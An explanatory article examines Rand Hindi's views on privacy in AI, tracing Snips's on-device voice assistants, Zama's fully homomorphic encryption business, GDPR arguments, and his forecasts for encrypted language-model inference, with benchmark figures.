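# Rand Hindi's views on private AI and the future of artificial intelligence

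## Who Rand Hindi is and what he has worked on

Rand Hindi is a French entrepreneur and investor who has built two companies on the idea that a computer service can be useful without its operator reading people's data. One of them, Snips, made voice assistants, and the speaker manufacturer Sonos bought it in 2019. The other is Zama, which he has run since 2020. It develops fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on data without decrypting it, so that only the key holder can read the result. His views on artificial intelligence grew out of this work. He argues that people can use AI without giving up their privacy, and he has made forecasts about machine intelligence, jobs and Europe's place in the industry.

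### From a teenage website to Zama

Hindi began programming at ten. In 1999, when he was fourteen, he and a friend built a social network that became popular with French teenagers. He traces his concern with privacy to that site. In January 2026, he told Stephen Sargeant of the podcast Around The Coin, in *The Future of Hardware and Software Integration*, that he had noticed he could see everybody's data just because he had built the site, and that this felt wrong to him. He gave much the same account in *The Holy Grail of Crypto Privacy* (2025), an interview on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless.

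Hindi told this story 25 years later, and he had a commercial interest in it because he was selling privacy software. When he described his career in Console's *Homomorphic encryption* (2022), a podcast for software developers, he mentioned the social network but drew no lesson from it. The story is still plausible, and both his later companies are consistent with it.

He then took a degree in computer science at University College London and, at 21, started a doctorate there. Team Digitale's *Rand Hindi* (2017), a biography on an Italian government site, gives the field of the doctorate as bioinformatics, while Hindi often calls it a PhD in AI. On Bankless he described it as AI "applied to biology". These descriptions are compatible, since he was using machine learning on biological data, but "a PhD in AI" makes him sound more like a career AI researcher than he was. His research was on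 DNA, which most people regard as private (he is less sure that it is), and it led him to conclude that the spread of AI would oblige people to hand more and more such data to companies.

With Snips, Hindi tried to build an AI company that did not need its customers' data, so its assistants ran on the customer's own device. Hindi says he did this work from 2015 to 2019, before the boom in large language models. These are AI systems trained on text that write their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. He now thinks he sold Snips at a good moment. Speaking to Bankless about how much money building AI would take, he said, "We were thinking tens of millions, not billions." His experience of running an AI company therefore comes from a time when models and budgets were much smaller.

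During the same years he was a member of the French Digital Council (Conseil National du Numérique), which advises the government on digital policy, and led its taskforce on AI and jobs. NEXT Conference's *Rand Hindi*, a speaker biography from slightly later in the Snips period, describes him as a former member who had focused on AI and privacy. He also lectured at Sciences Po in Paris.

Hindi came across FHE in 2015 while looking for ways to keep data confidential in AI. Through it he met Pascal Paillier, who invented an early homomorphic encryption scheme that carries his name. They founded Zama in 2020, with Hindi as chief executive and Paillier as chief technology officer. Hindi told Bankless that he deserved no credit for the cryptography and that the company's 37 PhDs were far smarter than he was. He is technically trained and has excellent colleagues, but his claims about what FHE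 can do are best checked with cryptographers.

### Zama's money and its position in 2026

Zama began by making tools for AI in the cloud. In 2022 Hindi still told Console that it was not a blockchain company, but it has since become one. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and Zama's main product hides the amounts people hold and transfer on blockchains, chiefly Ethereum.

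Zama raised about £850,000 in 2020 and £6 million in 2021, according to Maddyness, a French start-up news outlet. It raised a $73 million round in 2024. Another $57 million in June 2025 brought its total funding above $150 million and its valuation above $1 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Zama becomes 1st fully homomorphic encryption unicorn with $57M raise* (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *Zama raises $57M to build full encryption for public blockchains* (2025).

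In January 2026 Zama auctioned a crypto token, a tradable digital unit that customers use to pay for its service. Catenaa's *Zama Raises $118M in Encrypted Ethereum ICO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $118.5 million, but it also says 880 million tokens sold at $0.05 each, which comes to $44 million. The Block reported $121 million and explained the difference. Bidders had to convert their money into encrypted form before they could bid, and the larger figure counts all the money they converted, most of which bought no tokens. The price was still a success for Zama. It valued the full supply of 11 billion tokens at $550 million, ten times the minimum that The Block had reported before the sale.

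In August Zama's crypto token went on sale through the banking app Revolut, according to a company announcement published as Brave New Coin's *$ZAMA Lists on Revolut, Bringing Blockchain Privacy Into the Mainstream* (2026). In September Zama and its partners opened 16 investment pools in which depositors can earn interest without publicly revealing what they own. The press release, published as Brave New Coin's *Zama Opens Confidential Access to DeFi's Existing Yield Venues* (2026), describes Zama as a confidentiality protocol for finance on blockchains. It also reports that an earlier pool, launched in June, took in $40 million within seven weeks, and calls this proof of an established product category. That seems premature. In January Hindi put the assets on Ethereum at about $300 billion, so the pool held roughly one dollar in every 7,500.

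### Three ways to keep data from an AI provider

An AI provider normally sees whatever its users send. Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it to process it, and the data can then be sold, stolen or read by a curious employee. Hindi's arguments concern three ways to prevent this, which differ mainly in whom the user has to trust.

Snips used on-device processing, which means running the AI model on the user's own phone or speaker so that personal data never reaches a company's servers. The user has to trust the maker of the device and its software, who could in principle ship an update that starts sending recordings out.

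With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the model can stay on the company's server. The user's device encrypts the request, the server computes on it without being able to read it, and the user decrypts the answer. The user has to trust the mathematics, the programmers who turned it into software, and whoever holds the key.

Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor (a trusted execution environment, or enclave) that hides data from the machine's operator during processing. The data are readable inside the enclave, so the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way in. On Around The Coin, Hindi called enclaves "completely broken" and said that Intel itself had warned against using them for blockchains.

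FHE hides a user's data but does not show that the server ran the right computation. Hindi's interviewer on Bankless pressed him on this objection, which came from Eli Ben-Sasson, a founder of the rival cryptography company StarkWare. Hindi called it a fair point but said blockchains have already solved the problem by having many computers repeat the calculation and compare results, or by having one computer do the work and letting others challenge it. That works well enough for a ledger, but an AI company with a single bank of servers has no independent machines repeating its work. Its users would have to take the provider's word or ask for a separate mathematical proof, which Hindi also mentioned as an option.

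In 2022 Hindi told Console that users should keep their own keys and never send them to the service provider, but Zama's blockchain product works differently. Many people's encrypted balances have to interact on one ledger, so Zama uses a common key and splits it among 13 companies, including the wallet maker Ledger and the custody firm Fireblocks. Two thirds of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. The cryptographer Ian Miers has warned that someone holds the key in any FHE system, and that users should ask whether they trust whoever holds it. When Bankless raised this with Hindi, he agreed, but said that such reputable firms would destroy their own businesses by colluding.

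His interviewer raised what looks like the likelier danger, that governments would order the companies to decrypt. Hindi said he spends hours a day on such threats. He proposed spreading the companies across continents and explained that each must run its share of the system inside a hardware enclave. Zama therefore protects its own key partly with a technology that Hindi calls broken. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a weak safeguard can still add protection to a strong one. But users of Zama's main product must rely on companies, courts and chips as well as on mathematics. A private AI service in which each user kept the only key would require less trust.

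### Privacy and confidentiality

Hindi now talks about "confidentiality" more often than "privacy", a choice he explained on Bankless. He uses "privacy" for personal data, such as a bank account or a person's DNA. He uses "confidentiality" for all sensitive data, whether or not it concerns a particular person, so the term also covers a company's accounts or a hand of cards in online poker.

The interviewer asked whether the broader word was also weaker, implying that some parties could still look. Hindi said no, he meant "not public". His own examples somewhat support the interviewer's reading. In both podcasts he described how the issuer of a digital dollar could hide customers' balances from the public while giving itself the power to read them, much as a bank can see its customers' accounts. He told Around The Coin that "maybe this isn't about end to end encryption."

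At Snips, Hindi promoted privacy by design, which means building a service so that its provider cannot see personal data, rather than promising not to misuse it. A digital dollar that its issuer can read does not meet that standard, even if outsiders cannot read it. There are good reasons for this design, since issuers have to comply with financial law, and Hindi is open about the issuer's access. But his recent remarks about confidentiality do not necessarily apply to AI, where the provider is usually the party that users worry about.

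### What he sells and what he owns

Hindi has had a commercial stake in each technique he recommends. He advocated on-device processing while Snips was selling it, and he now advocates FHE while heading a company whose business depends on it. Trusted hardware, which he criticises, competes with FHE.

Hindi's stake in Zama is large. The company charges a small fee in its crypto token whenever someone encrypts or decrypts data through its system, and the system then destroys the tokens it collects. This tends to benefit everyone who holds the remaining tokens, and Hindi has said that Zama's staff and investors receive tokens. He told Around The Coin that he could see a path to Zama being worth $100 billion if most blockchain transactions ran on its encryption. He has owned cryptocurrency since 2013, and he says he may personally invest in start-ups that build on Zama's technology.

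Hindi also invests in other companies, and had backed more than 30 by 2022, according to Console. He now puts the number at about a hundred, mostly young firms in difficult technical fields and in longevity research, though the summary of the Around The Coin interview gives it as "over 50". He names only a few of them in these interviews, so it is hard to tell how many would gain if his forecasts about AI came true.

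None of this makes him wrong, but it does suggest giving more weight to statements that go against his commercial interests. For example, he admitted to Bankless that encrypting AI is not economically feasible at present, which a seller of FHE has every reason to keep quiet about. Even this admission deserves less weight than it would have in 2022, because it was less risky for Zama once its income no longer depended on AI customers, as was the case by December 2025.

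### The public record

Most of what is known about Hindi's views comes from Hindi himself. The sources from the Snips years are talks and articles about AI, covering privacy, machine intelligence and work. Those from after 2020 are mostly Zama's own posts, news stories that follow the company's announcements, and podcast interviews. Even the biographies seem to come from a text he wrote. Those from Team Digitale and NEXT Conference share whole sentences, including the odd statement that he was "elected as a TR35", meaning that *MIT Technology Review* put him on its annual list of innovators under 35.

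Hindi talks little about AI in his recent interviews, though they are long. In an hour and a half with Bankless, he spent about three and a half minutes on privacy in AI, after the interviewer raised it. The posts from his X account that the interviewer read aloud were all about blockchain. The French start-up publication Maddyness quoted a few sentences from him on AI at the time of the 2024 funding round. He mainly said that FHE was still too slow for AI, but that AI would probably bring in most of Zama's revenue within ten years.

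The interviewers also differ in how hard they challenge him. Sargeant admires him and mostly lets him talk. The Bankless interviewer is friendly too, but brought written objections from working cryptographers, and Hindi's replies to those are among the most informative things he has said in public. He has faced much less challenge on AI. His broadest claims about machine intelligence and employment date mainly from the Snips years, before there was much evidence from large language models to test them against.

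## Should privacy in AI be automatic?

Hindi has said for at least ten years that privacy in AI should be automatic. He gave his reasons most fully in *What I know about privacy and AI*, an interview that the start-up news site Wamda published in 2016, while he was running Snips.

Hindi argued that an assistant needs personal data to be useful. To find a good Japanese restaurant near someone's hotel, it has to work out where the hotel is from the person's emails, chat messages, calendar and location. A company that gathered all this on its own servers would become a target for "every hacker and government on the planet". Hindi said people did not have to choose between AI and privacy, although large companies wanted them to believe they did. In his view, those companies left data unprotected because their business models required access to it. Snips instead charged businesses for its technology,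 and a company could also sell memberships or run its recommendation software on the customer's phone. He thought people would pay for privacy, and saw the first signs of this in messaging apps and password managers. He concluded that privacy should be the default, so that nobody has to care about it.

Hindi proposed doing as much computing as possible on the user's device and using encrypted computation for the rest. Someone who wanted the data of a hundred million people would then have to hack a hundred million phones. That is a little optimistic, since phones share software and one flaw can expose many of them, but hacking them all would still be much harder than breaking into one server.

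Hindi's points about the need for intimate data and the danger of collecting it in one place are hard to dispute. His claims that privacy does not reduce quality and that people will pay for it are weaker. The second also fits badly with his conclusion, because people who never think about privacy are unlikely to pay extra for it. A manufacturer or legislator would have to make privacy the default.

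### What Snips could do on a small computer

Snips published its technical case in 2018. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade et al., 2018) described a voice assistant that worked offline on a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer with 1 GB of memory. *Spoken Language Understanding on the Edge* (Saade, Coucke et al., 2018) compared it with Google's cloud services.

The software handled a command in three steps. An acoustic model, a small neural network, turned the sound into probabilities for the basic units of speech. A language model turned those into a likely sentence. The last component identified what the speaker wanted, such as switching on a light, and the details, such as which room.

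At the time, language models for general speech could take up terabytes because they had to cover anything people might say. Snips gave each assistant a language model that covered only the requests that assistant could act on. Its engineers took an example like "play some music by The Rolling Stones", replaced the band's name with a placeholder, and had the software learn which sequences of words were likely in such patterns. They then filled the placeholder from a long list of artists, so the assistant could recognise requests that nobody had written down for it. It marked any word it recognised with low confidence as unknown and processed the rest of the request. Users could also add private names, such as those of their phone contacts, without the names leaving the device.

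This narrow focus made up for a weak acoustic model. The version of Snips's model that kept up with live speech on the Raspberry Pi had 2.6 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. On a standard test of people reading books aloud, it got 7.6% of words wrong in clear recordings and 19.6% in difficult ones. For general dictation, its error rate was nearly twice that of the standard open-source recipe, which got 4.2% and 10.6% wrong.

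Snips also had to train its models without recordings from its customers. It obtained up to a few thousand hours of speech from public and commercial sources, and simulated thousands of virtual rooms to add echo and noise. It also paid people online to write example requests. A worker would receive a task, such as switching on the bedroom lights, and write a sentence that someone might say. At least two of three other workers had to approve the sentence, and software then searched for mislabelled ones. Coucke and colleagues measured how well the software picked out the details of a request, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 examples instead of 10, the score for weather requests rose from 0.44 to 0.88. Snips could do without its customers' data partly because it could pay people to write enough examples, which is much less practical for open conversation than for requests about lights or weather.

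The table shows the percentage of spoken requests that each system understood perfectly in the tests by Saade and colleagues. For music, they replaced only the speech recognition in Snips's software with Google's.

| Request | Distance | Snips | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Close | 84.2 | 79.3 |
| Lights | 2 metres | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Music in English, 1,000 most popular artists | Close | 71.3 | 68.8 |
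| Music in English, 1,000 most popular artists | 2 metres | 42.1 | 58.8 |
| Music in English, artists ranked 9,000 to 10,000 | Close | 67.2 | 36.7 |
| Music in English, artists ranked 9,000 to 10,000 | 2 metres | 35.6 | 27.2 |

Snips did better at close range. At two metres, a more realistic distance for a kitchen speaker, Google was slightly ahead on lights and far ahead on popular artists. Snips had a big lead on obscure artists because its language model gave all artists similar weight, while Google's general-purpose recogniser gave rare names little weight. In French, Snips led at both distances. The company ran these tests itself but published the data so others could repeat them. On typed requests, Coucke and colleagues ranked Snips second overall, behind Microsoft's service and ahead of those from IBM and Google.

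For lights and music in 2018, Hindi was mostly right that people could have privacy without losing accuracy. But Snips kept its users' data private by doing a much narrower job than the assistant he described in 2016, which was meant to read emails and calendars and find restaurants.

### What Sonos did with the technology

By 2018 more than 13,000 developers had used Snips to create over 23,000 assistants. Sonos paid about $37.5 million for the company, according to *Sonos acquires Snips voice assistant* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and then closed the platform to outside users. *Sonos shutting down local voice option Snips* (2019), a post from the open-source home automation project Home Assistant, called this a very bad move that would push some people towards cloud assistants. Sonos's chief executive, Patrick Spence, wanted an assistant for music and had said, "We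 are not building an ask-anything assistant." One advantage of Snips's design was that the company had never collected its users' recordings, so it had none to pass on to Sonos.

The former Snips team released Sonos Voice Control in June 2022. *On-device voice control on Sonos speakers* (Coucke, Dureau and colleagues, 2022) explained that it ran on every voice-capable speaker Sonos had ever sold, responded about as fast as cloud assistants, and sent no audio out of the home. The paper also described a general-purpose assistant as a potentially intractable problem, which might justify large-scale data collection. This is a considerable concession from the people who built Snips. They were claiming that privacy requires no trade-off if the assistant sticks to one subject, whereas Hindi had claimed this for AI assistants in general.

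In autumn 2026 Sonos began offering a successor, Sonos 27voice, to a limited number of American customers. This one does answer general questions, and it handles vague requests; Sonos gives the example of asking for the album with a sardine tin on the cover. But it needs an internet connection. According to the privacy statement that Sonos (2026) updated in September, the new version sends recordings of commands to the company's cloud, which also processes transcripts of them. The upgrade is optional, users can switch back, and the older version still processes all speech on the speaker.

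Hindi's explanation of why companies want data does not fit this case well. Sonos mainly sells speakers, and it says that it does not use what 27voice infers from a command for advertising or profiling. It also owned Snips's technology and employed people who knew how to use it. Sonos most likely moved to the cloud because a speaker with an old, slow processor cannot run a model that contains information about sardine tins. The buyer's guide *5 Best Smart Speakers (2026)* notes that Amazon's Alexa also no longer allows local processing, because its new version, Alexa+, runs in the cloud.

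### What a phone can run in 2026

Hindi's claim holds up better for phones, which are much more powerful than speakers. Flagship phones can now run language models with about 4 billion parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That is about 1,500 times as many as Snips's acoustic model had. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reported that a small Google model lets Pixel phones plan trips, suggest recipes and control smart homes offline. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, described an Apple model with 20 billion parameters that is kept in a Mac's storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Such models seem able to find a restaurant near the hotel in someone's calendar, although the phone would still have to look up the restaurants online.

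Small models are less dependable, however. *Less Is More* (2026), a report on building one into a mobile game, describes what can happen when a model is asked for an answer in a fixed format that other software can read. A cloud model almost always complies, but a small model may stop halfway, translate the labels into another language, or get the format right and the content wrong. An assistant that acts on someone's behalf constantly has to pass such instructions to other programs. It also has to share the phone's memory and battery with everything else. For these reasons, *Proactive Computing* (2026) recommends that always-on assistants use the phone to sense and summarise, and the cloud to do the heavy reasoning.

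People with better hardware give up less capability when they run AI models on their own machines. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to score well on benchmarks.

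The trade-off between privacy and quality is smaller than the large companies suggested in 2016, and it depends on the task. It doesn't apply to jobs that a small model already does well, but it still affects the many people who want the best model available. Hindi's other remedy, encrypted computation, would remove the trade-off entirely if it were efficient enough to run a large language model.

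### "Nobody really cares"

Hindi has largely abandoned the idea that people will pay for private AI. In January 2026 he told Around The Coin that Zama had found its strongest demand in blockchain and had reorganised around it. Zama still had an AI product, and its encryption could also make targeted advertising confidential, but he said there was "just no demand" for this. People already trust Google with their data, but they cannot trust whoever runs the computers on a blockchain in the same way, because anybody can run one of them at home.

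He was blunter in May, in *The agentic boom is the product manager's revenge on the developer* (2026), an interview with The Big Whale, a French publication on digital assets. Private AI for companies "sounds compelling on paper", he said, but "in practice nobody really cares". He said companies trust serious suppliers, and claimed that nobody refuses to use Anthropic's model Claude on privacy grounds. Zama's own staff use it under a contract that forbids Anthropic from training its models on Zama's data. Someone could still steal the data from Anthropic's servers. FHE would solve this, but Hindi regards it as a security problem, and one that doesn't worry executives much. He sees more of a market once an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, leaves its provider's servers and starts making payments or trades on a blockchain.

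Hindi knows this market and has tried to sell to it, so his report that companies are not asking for encrypted AI is credible. His explanation is less certain. He says encrypted AI is still too expensive to use, so poor sales are weak evidence of whether customers would want it at an affordable price.

Some evidence also indicates that people care more about privacy than Hindi suggests. In their 2022 article, Coucke and colleagues cited a survey in which 43% of American owners of audio products said privacy concerns put them off smart speakers. Privacy was also the main reason Sonos customers gave for leaving voice assistants switched off. Sonos was about to launch a private assistant, so it had good reason to quote such figures. Still, suppliers can easily overlook these people, because those who avoid a product do not complain about it as customers.

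The contract is a weaker safeguard than Hindi makes it sound. He once wanted privacy by design to replace this sort of promise. It also does not help a private user who accepts standard terms and has no lawyer to negotiate better ones. Theft remains a risk, and a contract between two companies cannot stop a court or the police from demanding what one of them has stored. *5 Best Smart Speakers (2026)* mentions that the police have asked for smart speaker recordings as evidence, including in two murder cases in 2018 and 2019. Hindi named governments alongside hackers in 2016, but he left governments out when he explained why companies are comfortable with Claude.

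Hindi himself gave the best reply to "nobody really cares" when he told Bankless that nobody had asked for encrypted text messages either. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, Telegram offered encryption and people started using it. WhatsApp then switched it on for everyone, and now an unencrypted messaging app would be unthinkable. He said people wanted privacy once they realised they could have "the exact same service, but private".

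Hindi simplifies the history, since Telegram's ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted and the company can read them. WhatsApp is a better example because its users got encryption without having to choose it. But a messaging company only has to pass messages along, so encrypting them takes very little computation and leaves the service unchanged. An AI company has to compute on the messages. At present, a user who wants privacy has to accept either a smaller model that runs on a device or a very slow one that runs under encryption, and neither offers the same service. The example therefore supports Hindi's view that privacy should be automatic, but it also suggests that this won't happen in AI until the private version is about as good and as cheap.

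Hindi has kept his conclusion even though one of its premises no longer holds. By the time he spoke to Around The Coin he was talking about blockchains, but he still said that consumers should not have to care about privacy. He compared privacy to the small lock that a browser shows on an encrypted connection, which people barely notice.

### Would European law make it the default?

In 2017 Hindi expected the law to do much to protect privacy in AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, was due to take effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In an article for *Entrepreneur* magazine, *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Illegal in Europe Next Year?*, Hindi traced Europe's concern with privacy to the Second World War, when the French and German governments used central files on citizens to find and deport Jews.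 He argued that four of the law's principles made AI "as commonly practiced" virtually impossible, but he still welcomed the law.

The first was consent. A voice is personal data, so a smart speaker that sends voices to the cloud in theory needs permission from all ten guests at a dinner party. Hindi pointed out that processing speech on the device, which is what Snips sold, would avoid this. But the GDPR also accepts grounds other than consent. Sonos justifies voice processing by its contract with the customer and its legitimate interest in monitoring quality. The dinner guests have no contract with Sonos, so Hindi's question is still a good one, but cloud assistants have stayed on the market.

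The right to be forgotten raised a harder technical problem, because a model may already have learned from the data a person asks a company to delete. Retraining the model without that data is expensive, and Hindi hoped for algorithms that could make a model unlearn particular examples. A contract like Zama's avoids the problem by keeping the data out of training.

Hindi was most enthusiastic about data portability, the right to take one's data to a competitor. He imagined users leaving badly behaved companies en masse, depriving them of the data they needed to train their AI. But moving data to a new provider does not delete the old provider's copy. The user has to request deletion separately, and a model already trained on the data keeps its advantage in the meantime.

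Finally, he wrote that a "right to explanation" for automated decisions would effectively prohibit deep learning, the training of large neural networks, because nobody could explain what such networks were doing. Synced (2018) reported that Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor, had started an argument by tweeting that the GDPR would make deep learning illegal. The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that this would also outlaw human intelligence, since nobody can explain that either. Thomas Dinsmore of the software company Cloudera said that a duty to explain decisions need not affect how people train models. Researchers at Oxford had already questioned in January 2017 what the supposed right entailed.

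On the day the law took effect, Meyer (2018) still predicted in *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem* that AI was about to hit "a major blockage", but it did not. The European Parliament passed a separate law for AI in March 2024, and GZERO Media has since reported that its first restrictions are in force. AI itself was plainly legal, and legislators restricted particular uses of it. Hindi's own European company now sends its prompts to an American cloud model.

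Hindi wrongly read the GDPR as requiring the kind of privacy that Snips offered. He wrote that it forced companies to follow privacy by design, but it lets a provider collect and read personal data as long as the provider has a legal ground and respects people's rights. People can use those rights against a careless company, but the law does not make privacy automatic in Hindi's sense.

### Do companies want European AI?

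Hindi ended his 2017 article by calling the GDPR a way for Europe "to reclaim digital territory". He now doubts that being European helps to sell anything. He told The Big Whale that about 95% of Zama's blockchain customers are in the United States, Asia and Switzerland. He blames this on European institutions, which he says don't want blockchain to succeed. He conceded that the strategic case for European suppliers may be slightly stronger in AI, but said he had never seen a company use an inferior product because it was European. He thinks the best tools are mostly American because American companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and have decades of experience building large software businesses.

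This is one executive's impression, and he is not especially well placed to judge, since few of his customers are in the EU. But it is plausible for most companies, because a business that chose a worse model out of loyalty would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not.

But companies may also avoid depending on an American provider because they fear that a foreign government will demand their data or cut off their access. Instead of buying a European model, such a company can download one from anywhere and run it on its own machines, which keeps the data in-house. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that even with a single graphics card, it would be only about a year behind. That gap may matter to a software company competing on speed, but not to a hospital that wants its letters summarised. Hindi was talking about companies in a race, so his remark has little bearing on hospitals, ministries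 or armies.

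## Can a language model run on data it cannot read?

People can keep their data in-house by running a model on their own machine, but only if the machine is powerful enough and the model's owner is willing to share the model. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is meant for cases where either condition fails. In April 2023, Hindi predicted that FHE would work for large language models within five years.

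### Adding two numbers without seeing them

A toy version of FHE needs only school arithmetic. All sums wrap around at 1,024, as a clock wraps around at 12, so 1,259 becomes 235. The secret key is the number 5. To encrypt a message *m*, a whole number from 0 to 7, the user picks a random number *a* and a small random error, called noise, and works out

*b* = 5 × *a* + 128 × *m* + noise.

The encrypted message is the pair (*a*, *b*). Multiplying the message by 128 spaces out neighbouring messages, so a little noise cannot turn one into another.

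Suppose the user wants a server to add 2 and 3. To encrypt the 2, the user picks *a* = 200 and a noise of 3. That gives 1,000 + 256 + 3 = 1,259, which wraps around to 235, so the pair is (200, 235). To encrypt the 3, the user picks *a* = 77 and a noise of −2, which gives the pair (77, 767). The server adds the pairs and gets (277, 1002), without access to either original number. To decrypt this, the user subtracts 5 × 277 from 1,002. The result is −383, which wraps around to 641. Dividing 641 by 128 gives just over 5, which rounds to 5.

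The noise protects the key. Without it, anyone who knew the contents of a few encrypted messages could work out the key with simple algebra. An attacker could still break the toy version by trying every possible key, so real systems use a long list of secret numbers instead of one. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 1,024. Recovering such a list from noisy equations is a lattice problem, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

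But the noise also adds up. If the server adds 21 copies of the encrypted 2, the noise reaches 63 and the user can still decrypt the total correctly (allowing for the wrap-around). With 22 copies the noise reaches 66, which is more than half of 128, so the answer rounds to the wrong number. Multiplication makes noise grow faster, and a language model does billions of multiplications.

The remedy is called bootstrapping. Decryption is a calculation, so the server can carry it out under encryption, using a copy of the secret key that the user has encrypted. Rounding during decryption removes the old noise, and the server gets a fresh encryption of the same number with only a little noise. Bootstrapping takes far longer than an addition or multiplication and accounts for most of FHE's computing time.

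### From sums to a neural network

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and non-linear functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The weighted sums are fairly easy to compute on encrypted data, since the server knows the weights. The non-linear functions are harder, because additions alone cannot produce them.

Zama's version of FHE handles them with programmable bootstrapping, which removes noise and applies a function in the same step. The server writes the function's values around a wheel, turns the wheel by the encrypted number, and copies the value that ends up at the front. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the values for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 7, 3 and 5. An encrypted 2 turns the wheel two places and brings the 3 to the front. Whoever runs the server can't tell how far the wheel turned or which value the server copied.

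In *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* (2023), Zama encrypted one attention head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. An attention head calculates how much each token should draw on the others, and the smallest GPT-2 has 144 of them. The rest of the model ran unencrypted on the user's computer. Rounding the head's numbers to 4 bits kept 96% of the original accuracy, but a six-token sequence took 11,622 programmable bootstrappings.

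Most researchers who encrypt language models now use a different scheme, CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted value and works on all of them at once. It cannot look up a function in a table, so programmers have to approximate each function with additions and multiplications. Table lookups are better for single numbers and CKKS for long lists, so ROSETTA combines them. One of its tests computed softmax, the step that turns a list of scores into proportions. This took 44 seconds with CKKS alone, 58 with lookups alone, and 22 when only the division used a lookup.

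### One prompt, there and back

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe their system, THEMIS, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers and encrypts the lists with a key that never leaves the device. It also sends the server auxiliary keys that let it compute on the encrypted data but not decrypt it. The server runs all 32 layers of the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which the device decrypts.

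The auxiliary keys are inconveniently large. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts their total size at 10 to 50 GB for typical AI workloads, which is a lot to upload from a phone even once. Whoever runs the server can also see how long the prompt is and how many tokens the model writes.

That route produces only one token. To write a sentence, most systems send encrypted scores for all possible next tokens to the user's device, which decrypts them, chooses a token, encrypts it and returns it to the server. The device has to stay online throughout. Kanpak and Unat (2026) measured this method with GPT-2 small in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, and it took 4.7 hours to produce 16 tokens. Their own system, AR-HE, was the first to run the whole loop on the server with CKKS. The server picks the highest-scoring token under encryption and feeds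 it back into the model. It has to process every candidate each time, because skipping any would reveal something about the choice.

### The $5,000 token

Hindi made his forecast in *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*, a post on Zama's website that he announced on 19 April 2023. He estimated that an average-sized model would need up to a billion programmable bootstrappings to produce one token. An ordinary processor could do about 200 a second, at a cost of $0.001 per 200, so a billion would cost about $5,000. Hindi thought a token should cost at most $0.01, so FHE had to become 500,000 times cheaper.

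The target of a cent per token was lenient. At that price, a 500-token answer costs $5, whereas AI companies usually quote prices in dollars per million tokens.

Hindi expected the improvement to come from three trends. Compression would make language models at least twice as fast, and better cryptography would bring another factor of five within five years. Nearly all the rest would come from special chips. Several companies were aiming for a 1,000-fold speed-up with a first generation in 2025, and up to 10,000-fold with a second. Multiplying the best cases gives a 100,000-fold speed-up. Hindi expected that using about five chips would cover the remaining factor of five.

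That last step doesn't work. Five chips produce tokens five times as fast as one but cost five times as much, so the price per token stays at about $0.05. By Hindi's figures, five of the best chips would still need about ten seconds for each token.

The forecast also required progress to accelerate sharply. Closing a 500,000-fold gap in five years takes a 14-fold improvement every year. In the same post, Hindi said FHE had become 20 times faster in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. In December 2025 he told Bankless that Zama had made FHE about a thousand times faster in five years, or 4-fold a year, and was on track for 10-fold a year. At 4-fold a year, a $5,000 token would still cost about $5 after five years.

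These rates are only a rough guide, because they measure different things. Hindi gave the thousandfold figure while discussing confidential payments, which used to take minutes and now take about 20 milliseconds. The 500,000-fold figure is about the cost of running a language model and includes gains from compression and new chips as well as cryptography.

The chips are late. Pascal Paillier, Zama's technology chief, had also expected them on the market by 2025, he told TechRadar in *This company believes to have the solution to ChatGPT privacy problems*. But in December 2025 Hindi described a dedicated FHE chip as something Zama had yet to build, and Jayashankar and colleagues call such chips "currently impractical" for widespread use. They also found that several ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) working together came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest chip design they compared. This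 suggests that specialized chips would add less speed than Hindi hoped, although one chip might replace several GPUs.

He has also become less optimistic about model size. In 2023 he expected compression to help, but in December 2025 he told Bankless that models were so big, and computing power so scarce, that AI companies "cannot afford any extra computation cycles for confidentiality". He still thought encrypted AI would come, but gave no date.

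### What encrypted models can do in 2026

Most of the best results are for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. It is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Processing the prompt and writing the answer are separate steps, and researchers have made much more progress on the first.

In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the slightly smaller Llama-2-7B on encrypted input, and they later adapted their method to Llama-3-8B. A newer system, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), automatically divides the work among GPUs and is about as fast on eight of them as Park and colleagues' hand-tuned program. For generating text, the main systems besides AR-HE are ROSETTA and its predecessor, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026). Both store encrypted results from earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have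 to recompute them.

| System | Model | Job | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 1 GPU | 366 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 1 GPU | 85 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B | Read a 128-token prompt | 8 GPUs | 22 seconds |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | Write one token | 1 GPU | 97 seconds |
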